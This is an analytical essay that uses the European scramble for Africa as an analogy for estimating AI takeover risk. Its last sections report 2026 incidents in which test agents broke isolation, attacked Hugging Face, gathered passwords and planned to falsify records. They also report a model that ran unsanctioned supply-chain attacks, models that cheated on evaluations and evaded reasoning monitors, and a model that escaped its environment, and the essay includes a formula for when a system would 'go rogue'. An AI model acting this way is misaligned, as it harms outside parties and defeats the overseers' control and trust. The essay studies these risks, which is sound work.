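In the model, two rulers decide whether to compete for a prize, such as territory or glory. Competing has a fixed cost, because a ruler needs an army or navy and a way of collecting taxes before the first battle. Each ruler who competes then chooses how much more to spend on winning. The winner takes the whole prize.

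A simplified example shows how this can drive up spending. Let the prize be worth 100 and the fixed cost be 10, and let each ruler's chance of winning equal his share of what the two of them spend on the war. If both spend 25, each has an even chance of winning and gains 15 on average:

0.5 × 100 − 25 − 10 = 15

Neither ruler can do better by changing only his own spending. If one cut his to 20, his chance of winning would fall to 44 percent and his average gain to 14.4. If he raised it to 30, his chance would rise to 55 percent, but his average gain would fall to 14.5. With a prize of 200, each would spend 50. At the original prize, if the fixed cost were above 25, both would lose on average by entering, so at least one would stay out.

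Hoffman argues that military spending improved technology because rulers who kept paying for guns, ships and drill learned from their mistakes, and gunpowder weapons were new enough to leave plenty of room for improvement. In the nineteenth century the powers fought each other less but kept spending heavily in a kind of cold war, and they relied more on research than on experience in battle. Private adventurers had long been able to take such weapons overseas and found colonies with them.

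The sums were very large for poor countries. In the 1780s, military spending was more than 7 percent of national income in France and 12 percent in Britain, well over twice the level in China. The history of firearms also fits the model. *Imperialism and War Technology*, a summary of an article Headrick published in 1979, traces breech-loading guns from the Prussian needle gun to the Maxim gun. Prussia used the needle gun against Denmark and Austria in the 1860s, and Europeans later took its successors to Africa.

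Hoffman thinks rivalry led to innovation only when the size of the prize, the ease of raising money and the kind of weapons in use were also right. Indian rulers in the eighteenth century fought one another constantly, had competitive markets and quickly adopted the latest weapons, yet most of the innovations came from Europe. The Indian case is a serious problem for explanations of European technology that rely on competition alone, but Hoffman built his model to deal with it.

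Industry and rivalry raise conditional probabilities in different ways. A common cause makes one condition evidence for another only if the forecaster is unsure about the cause. In the imaginary histories, means and motive became independent once the pace of industrial growth was known. A forecaster in 1870 could not know how fast industry would grow, so better steamships would have been evidence of growth and therefore of a coming search for markets. But everyone in 1870 already knew that the European powers were rivals. That knowledge should have raised the forecaster's probabilities for both means and motive from the start, and a new rifle would have been little further evidence of rivalry. The forecaster would still have been unsure whether the rivalry would spread to Africa.

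### How one claim on the Congo led to the next

On the Congo, one advance after another gave other people a reason to act. Brazza returned to France from his first expedition in January 1879 and soon heard that Stanley had left for the mouth of the river. He did not know Stanley's secret orders but had a good idea of them. The navy minister was reluctant to pay for a rival expedition, so Brazza went out under the French committee of an international association that Leopold himself had founded. On that journey he made treaties with the Makoko, the king of the Bateke, and the French parliament ratified them in November 1882.

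Foeken traces three consequences. One was a race for the Kwilu-Niari basin, which offered a much easier route between the upper Congo and the Atlantic than the one the French had been using. Stanley had more men, more supplies and steamboats. In less than eighteen months he won control of nearly the whole basin and of the upper river as far as Stanley Falls, about 1,500 kilometres above Leopoldville. The French set up only three posts in the basin and a few on the north bank.

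Ratification also changed British policy. Portugal claimed the mouth of the Congo because its sailors had discovered it in 1482, but Britain had always refused to recognise Portuguese control that far north. It preferred an open coast where British merchants could trade freely. Ratification raised the prospect of a French trade monopoly, and Portuguese control now looked safer to Britain. In a treaty of 26 February 1884, Britain recognised Portugal's claim to both banks of the lower river in return for extensive trading rights.

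The treaty would have cut Leopold off from the sea. The French ratification had already led him to look for governments that would recognise his association as a sovereign power. His envoy obtained recognition from the United States on 22 April 1884 by misleading its government. The next day Leopold agreed to give France first refusal on the association's territory, which frightened Britain and Germany into preferring him to the French.

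In June, Bismarck told the British that their treaty with Portugal was unacceptable, and they abandoned it. He and the French prime minister, Jules Ferry, then organised the Berlin Conference. Ferry was happy to see Germany recognise Leopold's association in November, because he thought a state that had promised free trade would have no customs revenue and Leopold might have to sell it to France. Britain had little choice but to recognise the association too in December. Most of the bargaining over territory went on behind the scenes, so the conference lasted three months longer than planned.

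This is the clearest case of causation in the partition, because the order of events matches the reasons governments had for acting. Britain, in particular, had resisted the Portuguese claim for decades and gave in only after the French advance.

But governments were also responding to shared conditions, above all the depression and the spread of protectionism. In 1879 the French government officially kept its distance from Brazza, although Stanley was already on his way to the Congo. Three years later, when the mood in Paris was more protectionist, it took over Brazza's claims. A rival's advance was therefore a much stronger motive once people feared tariffs than when they still expected open markets.

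That fear could influence people even when it was mistaken. German traders worried that a convention between Britain and France had divided the whole west coast. The convention covered only the stretch from Senegal to Sierra Leone, and the two governments never ratified it, but German colonial campaigners still cited the threat of exclusion when arguing for colonies.

In 1875 a forecaster might reasonably have given each government a low probability of wanting territory on the Congo. Multiplying those probabilities to estimate the chance that several would want it at once would have been a bad mistake, because rivalry makes later claims much more likely once somebody has made one. Rivalry does little to explain the first claim, which Foeken attributes to the personal ambitions of Leopold and Brazza.

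### Conquests that made the next one easier

Territory that Europeans already held gave them ports, recruits and neighbours to worry about. Two years after Britain annexed Lagos, its administrator, John Glover, began recruiting Hausa soldiers there, many of them runaway slaves. In 1892 Hausa troops from Lagos took part in the British attack on the Yoruba kingdom of Ijebu. In 1857 the French governor of Senegal, Louis Faidherbe, founded the Tirailleurs Sénégalais, a corps of African infantry under French officers. Its soldiers did much of the fighting when France later advanced towards the Niger. They cost less than European troops and were much less likely to die of malaria, so coastal colonies gave Europeans a means of conquest that they could not have shipped from Europe.

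Treaties helped in a different way. Leopold could show Stanley's agreements with African leaders to other governments when he asked for recognition. Once those governments had granted it, rivals could no longer treat his territory as unclaimed. The treaties therefore protected him fairly well against other Europeans, though they gave him no army and little control over Africans.

New borders could also produce new motives. Foeken cites the historian Raymond Betts, who found that colonies mostly expanded into adjoining land. Betts thought unconquered territory next door was both "a provocation to worry and a source of temptation". An official who had just occupied one valley had to think about raids, smuggling or a rival in the next one.

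Conquerors could even preserve the advantage in weapons that had helped them. *Imperialism and War Technology* reports that Europeans took care to keep their newest guns away from Africans and Asians, and that groups which did obtain them were unusually hard to defeat. In 1890 the powers agreed in Brussels to restrict imports of modern firearms into most of tropical Africa. They could enforce such a rule better when they held more of the coast.

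Local allies are harder to classify, because it is unclear how far Europeans simply found this opportunity. Hoffman argues that Cortés's allies in Mexico joined him because his weapons could break the Aztec lines, allowing their own much larger forces to exploit the gaps. On this view, his technology helped create the opportunity. Buganda's leaders may have reasoned similarly when they helped the British against neighbouring kingdoms in the 1890s, though they also had their own quarrels with those neighbours. Such an alliance needs both an existing enmity and a newcomer who looks likely to win.

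The recruits from Lagos and Senegal are good evidence that one conquest could help cause another, but it is much less clear that this happened everywhere. Europeans held forts on the African coast for centuries without taking the interior, and in 1830 Britain was ready to withdraw most of its people from Sierra Leone. The partition almost stopped for about five years after 1885, which is odd if each gain reliably led to the next. Conquest could also provoke opposition, as it did among the Igbo. Holding Lagos made an attack on Ijebu more likely, but a forecaster who assumed that every coastal fort had the same effect would have expected the partition far too early.

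## Cases where a factor was missing, and what successful conquests cannot show

The recruits from Lagos and the race for the Congo both belong to a conquest that succeeded, which limits what they can show about whether means, motive and opportunity depend on one another. If all three are necessary, every successful conquest had all three, whether they produced one another or coincided by chance.

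The table gives two invented histories of 80 occasions on which a European power might have conquered an African state. In both, means, motive and opportunity are each present on 40 occasions, and conquest follows whenever all three are present. The three conditions are independent in the first history and tend to occur together in the second.

| Conditions that held | Independent | Linked |
|---|---|---|
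| All three (conquest) | 10 | 34 |
| Exactly two | 30 | 6 |
| Exactly one | 30 | 6 |
| None | 10 | 34 |

The conquests look the same in both columns. Counting them would help someone detect a link between means and motive only if they already knew how many occasions there had been and how common each condition was. The evidence of a link is in the occasions without a conquest. In the independent version, powers had a motive on 20 of 40 occasions when they had the means and on 20 of 40 when they didn't. In the linked version, they had a motive on 36 of 40 occasions with the means and on 4 of 40 without.

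Studying only failures is misleading too. In the independent version, 10 of the 30 failures with the means had a motive, compared with 20 of the 40 without the means. A motive therefore seems less likely when the means are present, but only because the sample leaves out every occasion that had all three conditions.

Real failures are also easier to find when somebody wanted to try. A failed expedition leaves letters, accounts and graves, while a government that never considered one leaves very little evidence. Historians are therefore more likely to notice a lack of means than a lack of motive.

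### Steamers without a scramble

Britain in the 1860s is a useful case because its government did record a lack of interest. Baikie had already taken a steamer up the Niger and back without losing anyone, and the navy had used quinine for years. But in February 1865 the MP Charles Adderley asked the House of Commons to investigate Britain's settlements in West Africa. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he quoted a description of the coast as "a hotbed of disease" and complained that the navy there cost nearly £1 million a year.

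Adderley chaired the committee, which heard from officers, merchants, missionaries and the explorers Richard Burton and David Livingstone. In June it published its resolutions in the House of Commons' *Report from the Select Committee on Africa (Western Coast)*. The committee concluded that Britain could not leave at once, but should take no more territory and offer no more African peoples its protection. Britain should prepare Africans to run the governments, "with a view to our ultimate withdrawal" from everywhere except, probably, Sierra Leone. The committee also wanted Britain to give up an island 150 miles up the Gambia River.

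Adderley's draft report explains why expansion looked unattractive. The troops cost about £130,000 a year, and none of the four settlements raised enough revenue to cover its spending. Trade in Sierra Leone had roughly doubled in ten years, but trade was falling on the Gold Coast, where the Dutch were the only other European power left.

The missing factor was therefore motive, at least if that means being willing to pay for more territory. This is fairly certain for the MPs on the committee, who put their view in writing. They also had access to steamships, since they recommended steam communication between the settlements. So the case is evidence against the idea that better tools are enough to make a government want an empire.

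It is much less certain that motive was the only factor missing. Adderley's speech was partly about disease, and that October The Spectator reported that Sierra Leone had 99 white men and 32 white women in a population of over 40,000. Europeans could trade and hold forts in 1865, but they did not yet have the machine guns that later made conquest cheaper. There was also little sign of the rivalry that made ministers fear exclusion in the 1880s.

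Not everyone on the coast shared the committee's view. According to Adderley's draft, each settlement had gained territory "in spite of injunctions from home". Officials had taken land to protect trade, raise customs revenue or keep troublesome neighbours at a distance, and he thought existing policy inevitably led to more expansion. In 1874, according to Hansard, a former member of the committee told the Commons that its report had been "almost disregarded", apart from some changes in how the settlements were governed. Hansard also records another MP arguing that year that Britain should stay on the Gold Coast because conditions had changed so much since 1865. The historian Trevor Getz notes in *Industrial Imperialism, the “New” Imperialism* that by the 1880s Britain had reversed the policy of pulling back.

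### Portugal's long failure

Portugal, by contrast, had motives to expand, but its authority in Africa often reached no further than its forts. It captured Ceuta in Morocco in 1415 partly for strategic reasons, such as gaining some control over the Straits of Gibraltar, according to Disney's *A History of Portugal and the Portuguese Empire*. EBSCO, a reference publisher, lists wealth, the spice trade and the spread of Catholicism among the motives for Portugal's later expansion.

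In 1569 King Sebastian of Portugal appointed Francisco Barreto to conquer the Mutapa Empire, south of the Zambezi. Sizzltek's online encyclopaedia article *Zimbabwean–Portuguese conflicts* reports that Barreto left Portugal with 1,000 men and reached Sena, on the Zambezi, with 700. Malaria and the rainy season then badly weakened them, and they struggled to beat even one of Mutapa's vassals. The numbers may be rough, but the expedition was not obviously too small, since Cortés and Pizarro had invaded far larger empires with similar or smaller Spanish forces.

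Headrick argues in *Imperialism and Technology* that disease was the main obstacle. If so, Portugal lacked the means to keep its soldiers alive, although malaria could also count as a missing opportunity. The judgement is fairly secure because the motive is well documented and the king paid for the attempt.

The comparison with Spain is less clear. Disease had helped the Spaniards, so Portugal's failure cannot show how the Spaniards would have done if disease had favoured neither side. Headrick also points out that some peoples on the grasslands of North and South America held off European conquest for a long time.

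Portugal's history also limits the claim that a strong motive produces the means. Portugal had wanted African territory for centuries without finding any protection against malaria comparable to quinine. The British doctors who worked out how to use quinine on the Niger could start from a drug that chemists had already isolated.

### Ethiopia and Liberia

Italy had the motive to take Ethiopia and was willing to fight for it. In 1889 it signed the Treaty of Wuchalé with Emperor Menelik II. *The Battle of Adwa* (Milkias and Metaferia, eds., 2005) explains that the Amharic text of Article 17 respected Ethiopia's independence and the Italian text did not. The Italian negotiator had led Menelik to believe that the two texts were identical. When Italy refused to accept the Amharic version, Menelik renounced the treaty. He sought foreign loans, expanded trade and bought weapons.

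Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, estimates that Menelik's army had up to 100,000 breech-loading rifles by 1896. He had bought many of them from Italy before relations broke down. Forgotten Weapons' *The Gras in Ethiopia* adds that Russia armed the Ethiopians as fellow Orthodox Christians, while France did so to block Italian expansion. Rivalry between European powers, which had given Leopold II an opening on the Congo, thus helped Ethiopia arm itself against Italy.

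The Italian and Ethiopian armies met near Adwa on 1 March 1896. Macmillan's *Ways of the World with Sources* describes a much larger Ethiopian army routing an Italian force that included many African soldiers. Italy kept its colony of Eritrea but failed to take the rest of the country.

At Adwa, Italy lacked both a large advantage in weapons and a divided opponent, and it is hard to say which absence mattered more. Milkias and Metaferia emphasise unity, because Menelik had won over rival nobles whom the Italians were trying to turn against him. Guns probably did not create that unity. Caulk's *Firearms and princely power in Ethiopia in the nineteenth century* (1972) finds that rifles and even machine guns had spread widely enough by about 1900 to reinforce the old fragmentation of power. A well-armed noble could be more useful to the emperor in war but was also harder to control.

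The Italians' mistakes are another possible cause. A review of Headrick's book in the history journal Connections mentions Ethiopia as a place where over-confident attackers wasted their technological advantage. With only one battle to study, we cannot separate the effects of rifles, numbers, unity and Italian errors. The result also did not last, because Italy invaded again and ruled Ethiopia for about five years from 1936.

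Liberia is the least certain of these cases. Black settlers from the United States founded it, and it became independent in 1847. By 1900 Britain and France clearly had the means to take it, since they had conquered territory on either side of it. They lacked enough motive, opportunity or both. Liberia's American connection may have made annexation diplomatically awkward, and Britain and France may each have preferred an independent Liberia to one that belonged to the other. Without a failed invasion or a clear decision not to invade, it is difficult to choose between these explanations.

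Liberia stayed independent, but Britain and France took land it claimed, and the settlers and their descendants ruled over a much larger indigenous population. It is reasonable to say that Liberia escaped colonisation if that means rule by a European state, but less reasonable if it means rule by outsiders.

### When the target arms itself

Menelik's rifles look like an example of negative dependence. The more plainly Italy wanted Ethiopia, the more reason Menelik had to arm it against attack. Multiplying the chance that Italy had a motive by the chance that Ethiopia was weak, each judged separately, could therefore overestimate the chance of both.

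However, he did not build up his strength only because of the Italian threat. Milkias and Metaferia's collection traces his close relations with Italy back to 1876, when he was still a regional king with rivals at home. Until he became emperor in 1889, he dealt with foreign powers mainly to gain support for his claim to the throne. He was also conquering territory. He would therefore have had some of his weapons even if Italy had never threatened him. His arms purchases after the treaty dispute are better evidence that the threat made a difference.

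He also had several years' warning, money to spend and foreign governments willing to sell him arms. African rulers who met a European column with less warning had no such chance, and the powers' 1890 agreement to restrict arms imports made it harder for others to follow his example. A threat makes its target harder to conquer only if the target notices it in time and can respond. The same condition applies to AI developers who might tighten their safeguards after an incident.

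Headrick describes a slower version of the same process. Around 1900, he writes, peoples outside the West began to acquire weapons and learn tactics like those Europeans had used successfully for a generation. Europeans and Americans turned to aircraft to restore their lead. After the Second World War, France, the Soviet Union and the United States controlled the air but still lost to insurgents with weak air defences in mountains, forests, wetlands and cities.

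These reversals are why he distinguishes lasting power over nature from power over people, which is often short-lived. Quinine protects a soldier from malaria however many soldiers have used it before, because the parasite cannot plan a response, although it can evolve resistance. People can plan a response. Some copy the new technology, as Japan did successfully and Egypt tried to do with less success in the early nineteenth century, while others resist with simple tools.

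Copying could be a mistake, though. The *Connections* review highlights Headrick's account of warriors who gave up effective spears or bows for guns that worked less well, because a gun let them stay further from the enemy. The spread of firearms therefore did not reduce the European advantage everywhere, and in most of Africa the reduction came too late to stop the conquest. Headrick's argument bears more on how long Europeans could hold their empires than on whether they could win them.

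### Counting the places that escaped

Statistical studies can deal with the selection problem more directly by including countries that Europeans never colonised. *Determinants and Economic Consequences of Colonization* (Ertan, Putterman and Fiszbein, 2012) compared 111 countries outside Europe, which held about 95 percent of the non-European population. Western European powers colonised 92 of them between 1463 and 1937. The other 19 included Japan, China, Thailand, Turkey and Liberia.

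They used one regression to predict whether a country was colonised and another to predict when. Their measures of early development were the length of a country's history of statehood, the time since its people adopted farming, and the technology they used in 1500. They also included malaria, latitude and distance from Europe along the sea routes used before the Suez and Panama canals.

Countries with more early development were less likely to become colonies, and those that did were colonised later. Distance also reduced the chance of colonisation, and a kilometre by land reduced it about 11 to 16 times as much as a kilometre by sea. Malaria delayed colonisation but had no significant effect on whether it happened. This fits with disease having kept Europeans out of the African interior until they found a way to deal with it.

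Together these factors accounted for over half of the variation in whether countries were colonised and a little under half of the variation in when. But among the 62 colonised countries in Africa and Asia, the measures of early development accounted for only 6.8 percent of the variation in timing, compared with nearly a quarter among all 92 colonised countries.

The regression for timing covers only countries that were eventually colonised, so selection could bias its results. *Who was colonized and when?* (Ertan, Fiszbein and Putterman, 2016), the published version of the study, estimated the two equations jointly to correct for this. The results for early development held up, but those for disease, distance and latitude depended more on which countries were in the sample.

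A rival study, *Land productivity and colonization*, examined 136 present-day countries between 1462 and 1922. It found that Europeans were more likely to colonise places with naturally productive land, and that several factors from the earlier research were no longer significant once productivity was included. Productive land is closer to a motive, since settlers needed food and Europe wanted imports, while early statehood and technology are closer to a lack of opportunity, because they helped a society defend itself. The disagreement therefore affects which of the historians' headings best explains colonisation.

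Neither study shows whether means, motive and opportunity depend on one another. Testing that would require a measure of how much Europeans wanted each place that was independent of whether they could take it, and nobody has one for 1870. Ertan and colleagues also admit that some countries might have become Western European colonies, or become them sooner, if the Ottoman and Russian empires had not existed, so a country that another empire had already taken is not good evidence of successful resistance.

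Africa is a particularly hard place to look for such evidence. Liberia is the only African country among the 19 that were never colonised, since the main analysis counts Ethiopia's five years under Italy as colonisation. That leaves almost no variation in the outcome. The conquest also created many of the countries being compared. A modern dataset counts Nigeria as one country because British rule made it one, but the British fought Benin, the Sokoto Caliphate and the Igbo in separate campaigns.

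### Why forty colonies are not forty trials

The forty-odd colonies that Koponen counts went to seven European claimants who were watching one another, so the partition was not about forty separate tests of the same combination of causes. Getz writes that nationalism led imperialists to take new colonies before their competitors could. On the Congo, one claim prompted the next, so those claims are not independent evidence of how often governments want African territory.

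Statisticians have a simple formula for how much such connections matter. If *n* observations all have the same correlation *ρ* (rho) with one another, they are only as informative about the average as this number of independent observations:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.1 between them, 40 colonies provide about as much evidence as 8 independent cases. With a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much as 2. Nobody knows the real correlation, which was probably higher between neighbouring claims on the Congo than between Morocco and Mozambique. But even a weak correlation caused by the same rivalry removes most of the apparent evidence.

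This applies to failures too. The same diseases caused many of the unsuccessful attempts to enter the African interior over the nearly four centuries before the 1840s, so a forecaster at that time could not safely have counted each failure as further evidence that Europeans would never conquer it. Once Europeans could control malaria, most of those failures were no longer a good guide to whether later attempts would succeed.

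## Whether the AI stages depend on one another

Researchers can compare how a weaker and a stronger AI model handle the same task, whereas historians can't rerun the partition of Africa to see what would have happened without quinine. By December 2026, researchers had made several such comparisons. A series of incidents that year also showed how developers react when their systems misbehave.

Links between the stages do not invalidate Carlsmith's multiplication, but they affect how high his later values should be.

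### Capability and deployment

People have more reason to deploy a system that can do more of their work. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, models in 2025 could complete hour-long software engineering tasks more than 40 percent of the time, up from less than 5 percent two years earlier.

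Cost also affects whether companies use AI agents. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that looked for ways to train misbehaviour out of other models. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human experts who supplied competing ideas earned $150 an hour. A team of five agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea, at a cost of about $130. The $130 excludes the processors used for training, and the humans had only one attempt at each idea. Even so, these prices would give a company a strong incentive to use the agents.

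People may also keep using a system that they know has misbehaved. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain that they relied on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to read the agents' records, although copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that Sol had misled them, but many of the records were enormous, and they could not have finished in time without AI. Their decision illustrates the concern in Carlsmith's third premise, which is about unsafe systems that still look attractive to deploy.

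However, capability can also lead to restrictions. OpenAI's safety rules include a "critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached this threshold. It later concluded that Astra had. This meant it needed safeguards against criminals using the model and against unauthorised actions by the model itself. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra, so the rule added requirements for deployment but did not prevent it.

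### Competition as a common cause

A company that fears falling behind may develop its systems faster and test them less. Competition would then be a common cause of greater capability, earlier deployment and weaker safeguards, much as rivalry over the Congo gave several governments a reason to claim land at once.

This is hard to test because all the leading developers have competitors, so there is no comparison group without competition. Competition is also already common knowledge, as European rivalry was in 1870, so it doesn't justify raising the stage values again with each new model.

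There is some evidence that commercial pressure makes oversight harder. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI removed from Wijk and colleagues' report details of how it had trained and used the main model in the Hugging Face attack. Companies keep such details secret partly because of competitors, and the secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to work out why the model misbehaved. But OpenAI did not avoid scrutiny altogether, since it invited the investigators in and gave them more than a thousand transcripts.

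Safeguards against misuse have improved despite the competition. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology reports that AISI's testers once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. For a later generation of models they needed several hours, roughly a 40-fold improvement. They could still get past the protections of every system they tested. These tests also measure only how well a model resists people who want to misuse it, so a model could do well on them and still take unauthorised actions of its own.

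### Why a stronger system might break the rules more often

Carlsmith's 2025 framework gives a reason to expect capability and power-seeking to go together, because a more capable system is more likely to succeed if it goes rogue. Rearranging his inequality gives the chance of success, *p*, above which going rogue is the better choice:

*p* > (value of the best alternative + dislike of failure) ÷ (pay-out − dislike of the path + dislike of failure)

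A hypothetical system values its goal at 10, dislikes the path to it by 1 and failure by 4, and has an honest option worth 2. It will break the rules if its chance of success is above 6 ÷ 13, or 46 percent, so raising that chance from 30 to 60 percent would lead it to abandon the honest option.

But a more capable system may also do better by honest means. If the honest option is worth 5, the threshold rises to 69 percent, and a system with a 60 percent chance of getting away with breaking the rules stays honest after all. If the honest option is worth nothing, the threshold falls to 31 percent. So greater capability should lead to more rule-breaking mainly where a system's ability to get away with it grows faster than its ability to succeed honestly.

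### The attack on Hugging Face

Many of the OpenAI agents had no honest way to succeed. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program using one specified flaw. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI had also switched off Sol's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking, to test the model's abilities.

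The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent, and the rest were copies of Sol.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to pass their tests. Within hours they had found a way to produce the right answers without completing the tasks. But they expected an automated scorer to read their records and reject any answer they had obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

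Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack went beyond their instructions, but they joined it anyway. They also acquired passwords, access to other computers and methods for falsifying their own records. This supports a modest version of instrumental convergence, because access to other people's computers was useful even for a goal as small as a test score.

None of this shows a wish to take over. In the cases the investigators saw, agents that discussed falsifying their records aimed to fool the scorer and did not mention deceiving people. The investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, or how their training had led to this behaviour.

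The attack is also only weak evidence that capability causes misbehaviour. All the conditions held, as in a successful conquest, and there was no weaker model in the same position to compare. The 700 agents did not decide independently, because nearly all were copies of one model and they read one another's messages. Of the 533 that were already active on the message board, over 90 percent joined soon after a few had found a way in.

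It is better evidence that deployment can increase capability, much as colonies gave Europeans recruits for the next conquest. Together the agents achieved things that probably none of them could have achieved alone, sometimes because one agent risked failing its own task to get information for the others. A developer who tests a single copy might therefore underestimate what thousands of copies can do. But the investigators warn that the AI tools they relied on may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

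### Weaker and stronger models in the same test

AISI's comparison of three OpenAI models in September 2026 comes closer to testing whether more capable systems misbehave more. AISI looked for *supply-chain attacks*, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that the real target uses. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack, on software outside the scope of the test, in 29.2 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none.

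The tests took place entirely in a simulation, and AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, Astra proposed the attack after receiving a summary of earlier attempts that had failed, so the honest option may again have looked unpromising. AISI then rewrote the instructions to make clear that only certain local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack.

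Astra often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked for permission. AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have recognised the simulation and acted differently because of it.

The percentages count completed attacks, so they combine how often a model tries with how often it succeeds. Skill alone could explain the difference between Astra and Sol. If both had tried in 40 percent of runs, and Astra had succeeded in 73 percent of its attempts and Sol in 16 percent, their totals would have been 29.2 and 6.4 percent, almost exactly what AISI found.

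The models' skills did differ greatly. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra nevertheless succeeded in every run it completed, while Sol always failed. AISI had told the models to attack the network, so the test measured ability rather than obedience. It was also easier than attacking a real company, because no human defenders were watching and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

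Skill probably does not fully explain the supply-chain results. AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activity more often than earlier OpenAI models, which suggests that it also tried more often. But the result does not measure a desire for power. According to SecurityBrief UK, AISI thinks an agent behaved this way because it persistently pursued the objective it had been given.

Other comparisons show no steady increase in misbehaviour. The Decoder gives AISI's figures for how often five models cheated in cyber evaluations:

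| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4's figure comes from 475 runs, so chance alone could easily move it by 3 percentage points in either direction. If AISI ran the other models about as often, the differences between the three OpenAI models may also be due to chance. GPT-5.5 also cheated in more than a tenth of these runs but never completed a supply-chain attack, so the answer depends on which kind of misbehaviour researchers measure.

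OpenAI's own tests suggest the opposite of AISI's supply-chain results. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites a simulation of 54,218 tasks that produced 34 serious misbehaviour flags for Astra and 73 for Sol, although Astra searched for credentials more often. OpenAI says Astra is less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

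OpenAI has an interest in showing this, but both findings could be true. A model might behave better across ordinary tasks and worse in a difficult security test with its filters off. That kind of security test is more useful for estimating takeover risk, because a takeover attempt is likely to depend on rare, serious failures rather than average behaviour.

In another evaluation, AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. OpenAI notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use their internet access, and AISI considers this a possible cause. A better instruction might have prevented some of the harm without making the models less capable.

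Greater capability may also make misbehaviour harder to detect. Developers often monitor a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes while working on a task. OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade these monitors, though mostly in tests that instructed them to. This links means to opportunity, as in Carlsmith's example of the contractor whose hacking skill gives him access to the bank account.

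### How incidents slow development

The same incidents also led developers to pause some training. Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (18 August 2026) that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped its restricted environment. Anthropic also paused some of its training in 2026.

In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision Punto Informatico attributes to the kind of behaviour AISI had found in GPT-6 Astra. Both decisions are examples of negative dependence, because signs of misalignment made further training and deployment less likely. As with Ethiopia's rearmament, people saw a threat and had time to respond.

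The September pause lasted only 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. The British government said in 2025 that the length of cyber tasks AI systems can complete was doubling every eight months. At that rate, even if the pause had stopped all progress, it would have left that length only about 3 percent shorter than without the pause.

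Shelving one model did not delay its successor for long either. By December, AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra, and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model broke into Zero Energy in all 12 attempts. A typical run cost $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The repairs made during the pause may have mattered more than the lost time. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its systems, and fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

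Wijk and colleagues report that on 4 July, agents caused an outage in the software store that other agents later used to plan the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI paused several evaluations, fixed the flaw that had given agents administrator access, and wiped the agents' messages. It approved new experiments on 7 July. By the next day agents were communicating again, and the main attack came on 11 July. Carlsmith expected small failures to serve as warnings. Here OpenAI noticed the warning and acted on it, but its response was too narrow to prevent the attack.

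Developers can also only respond to misbehaviour they notice. Suppose 30 of 100 models are misaligned, and 20 of those misbehave in tests. If the developer shelves the 20 and releases the rest, 12.5 percent of the released models are misaligned, down from 30 percent. But the 10 remaining misaligned models have already passed one set of tests, so later checks may miss them too. A forecaster should then lower the probability that a released model is misaligned, but raise the probability that a misaligned one will escape detection.

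### Using AI systems to improve alignment

Greater capability could make misalignment less likely if AI systems become good at alignment research. Chen and colleagues tested this on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, power-seeking and *sycophancy* (agreeing with a user's stated belief instead of telling the truth).

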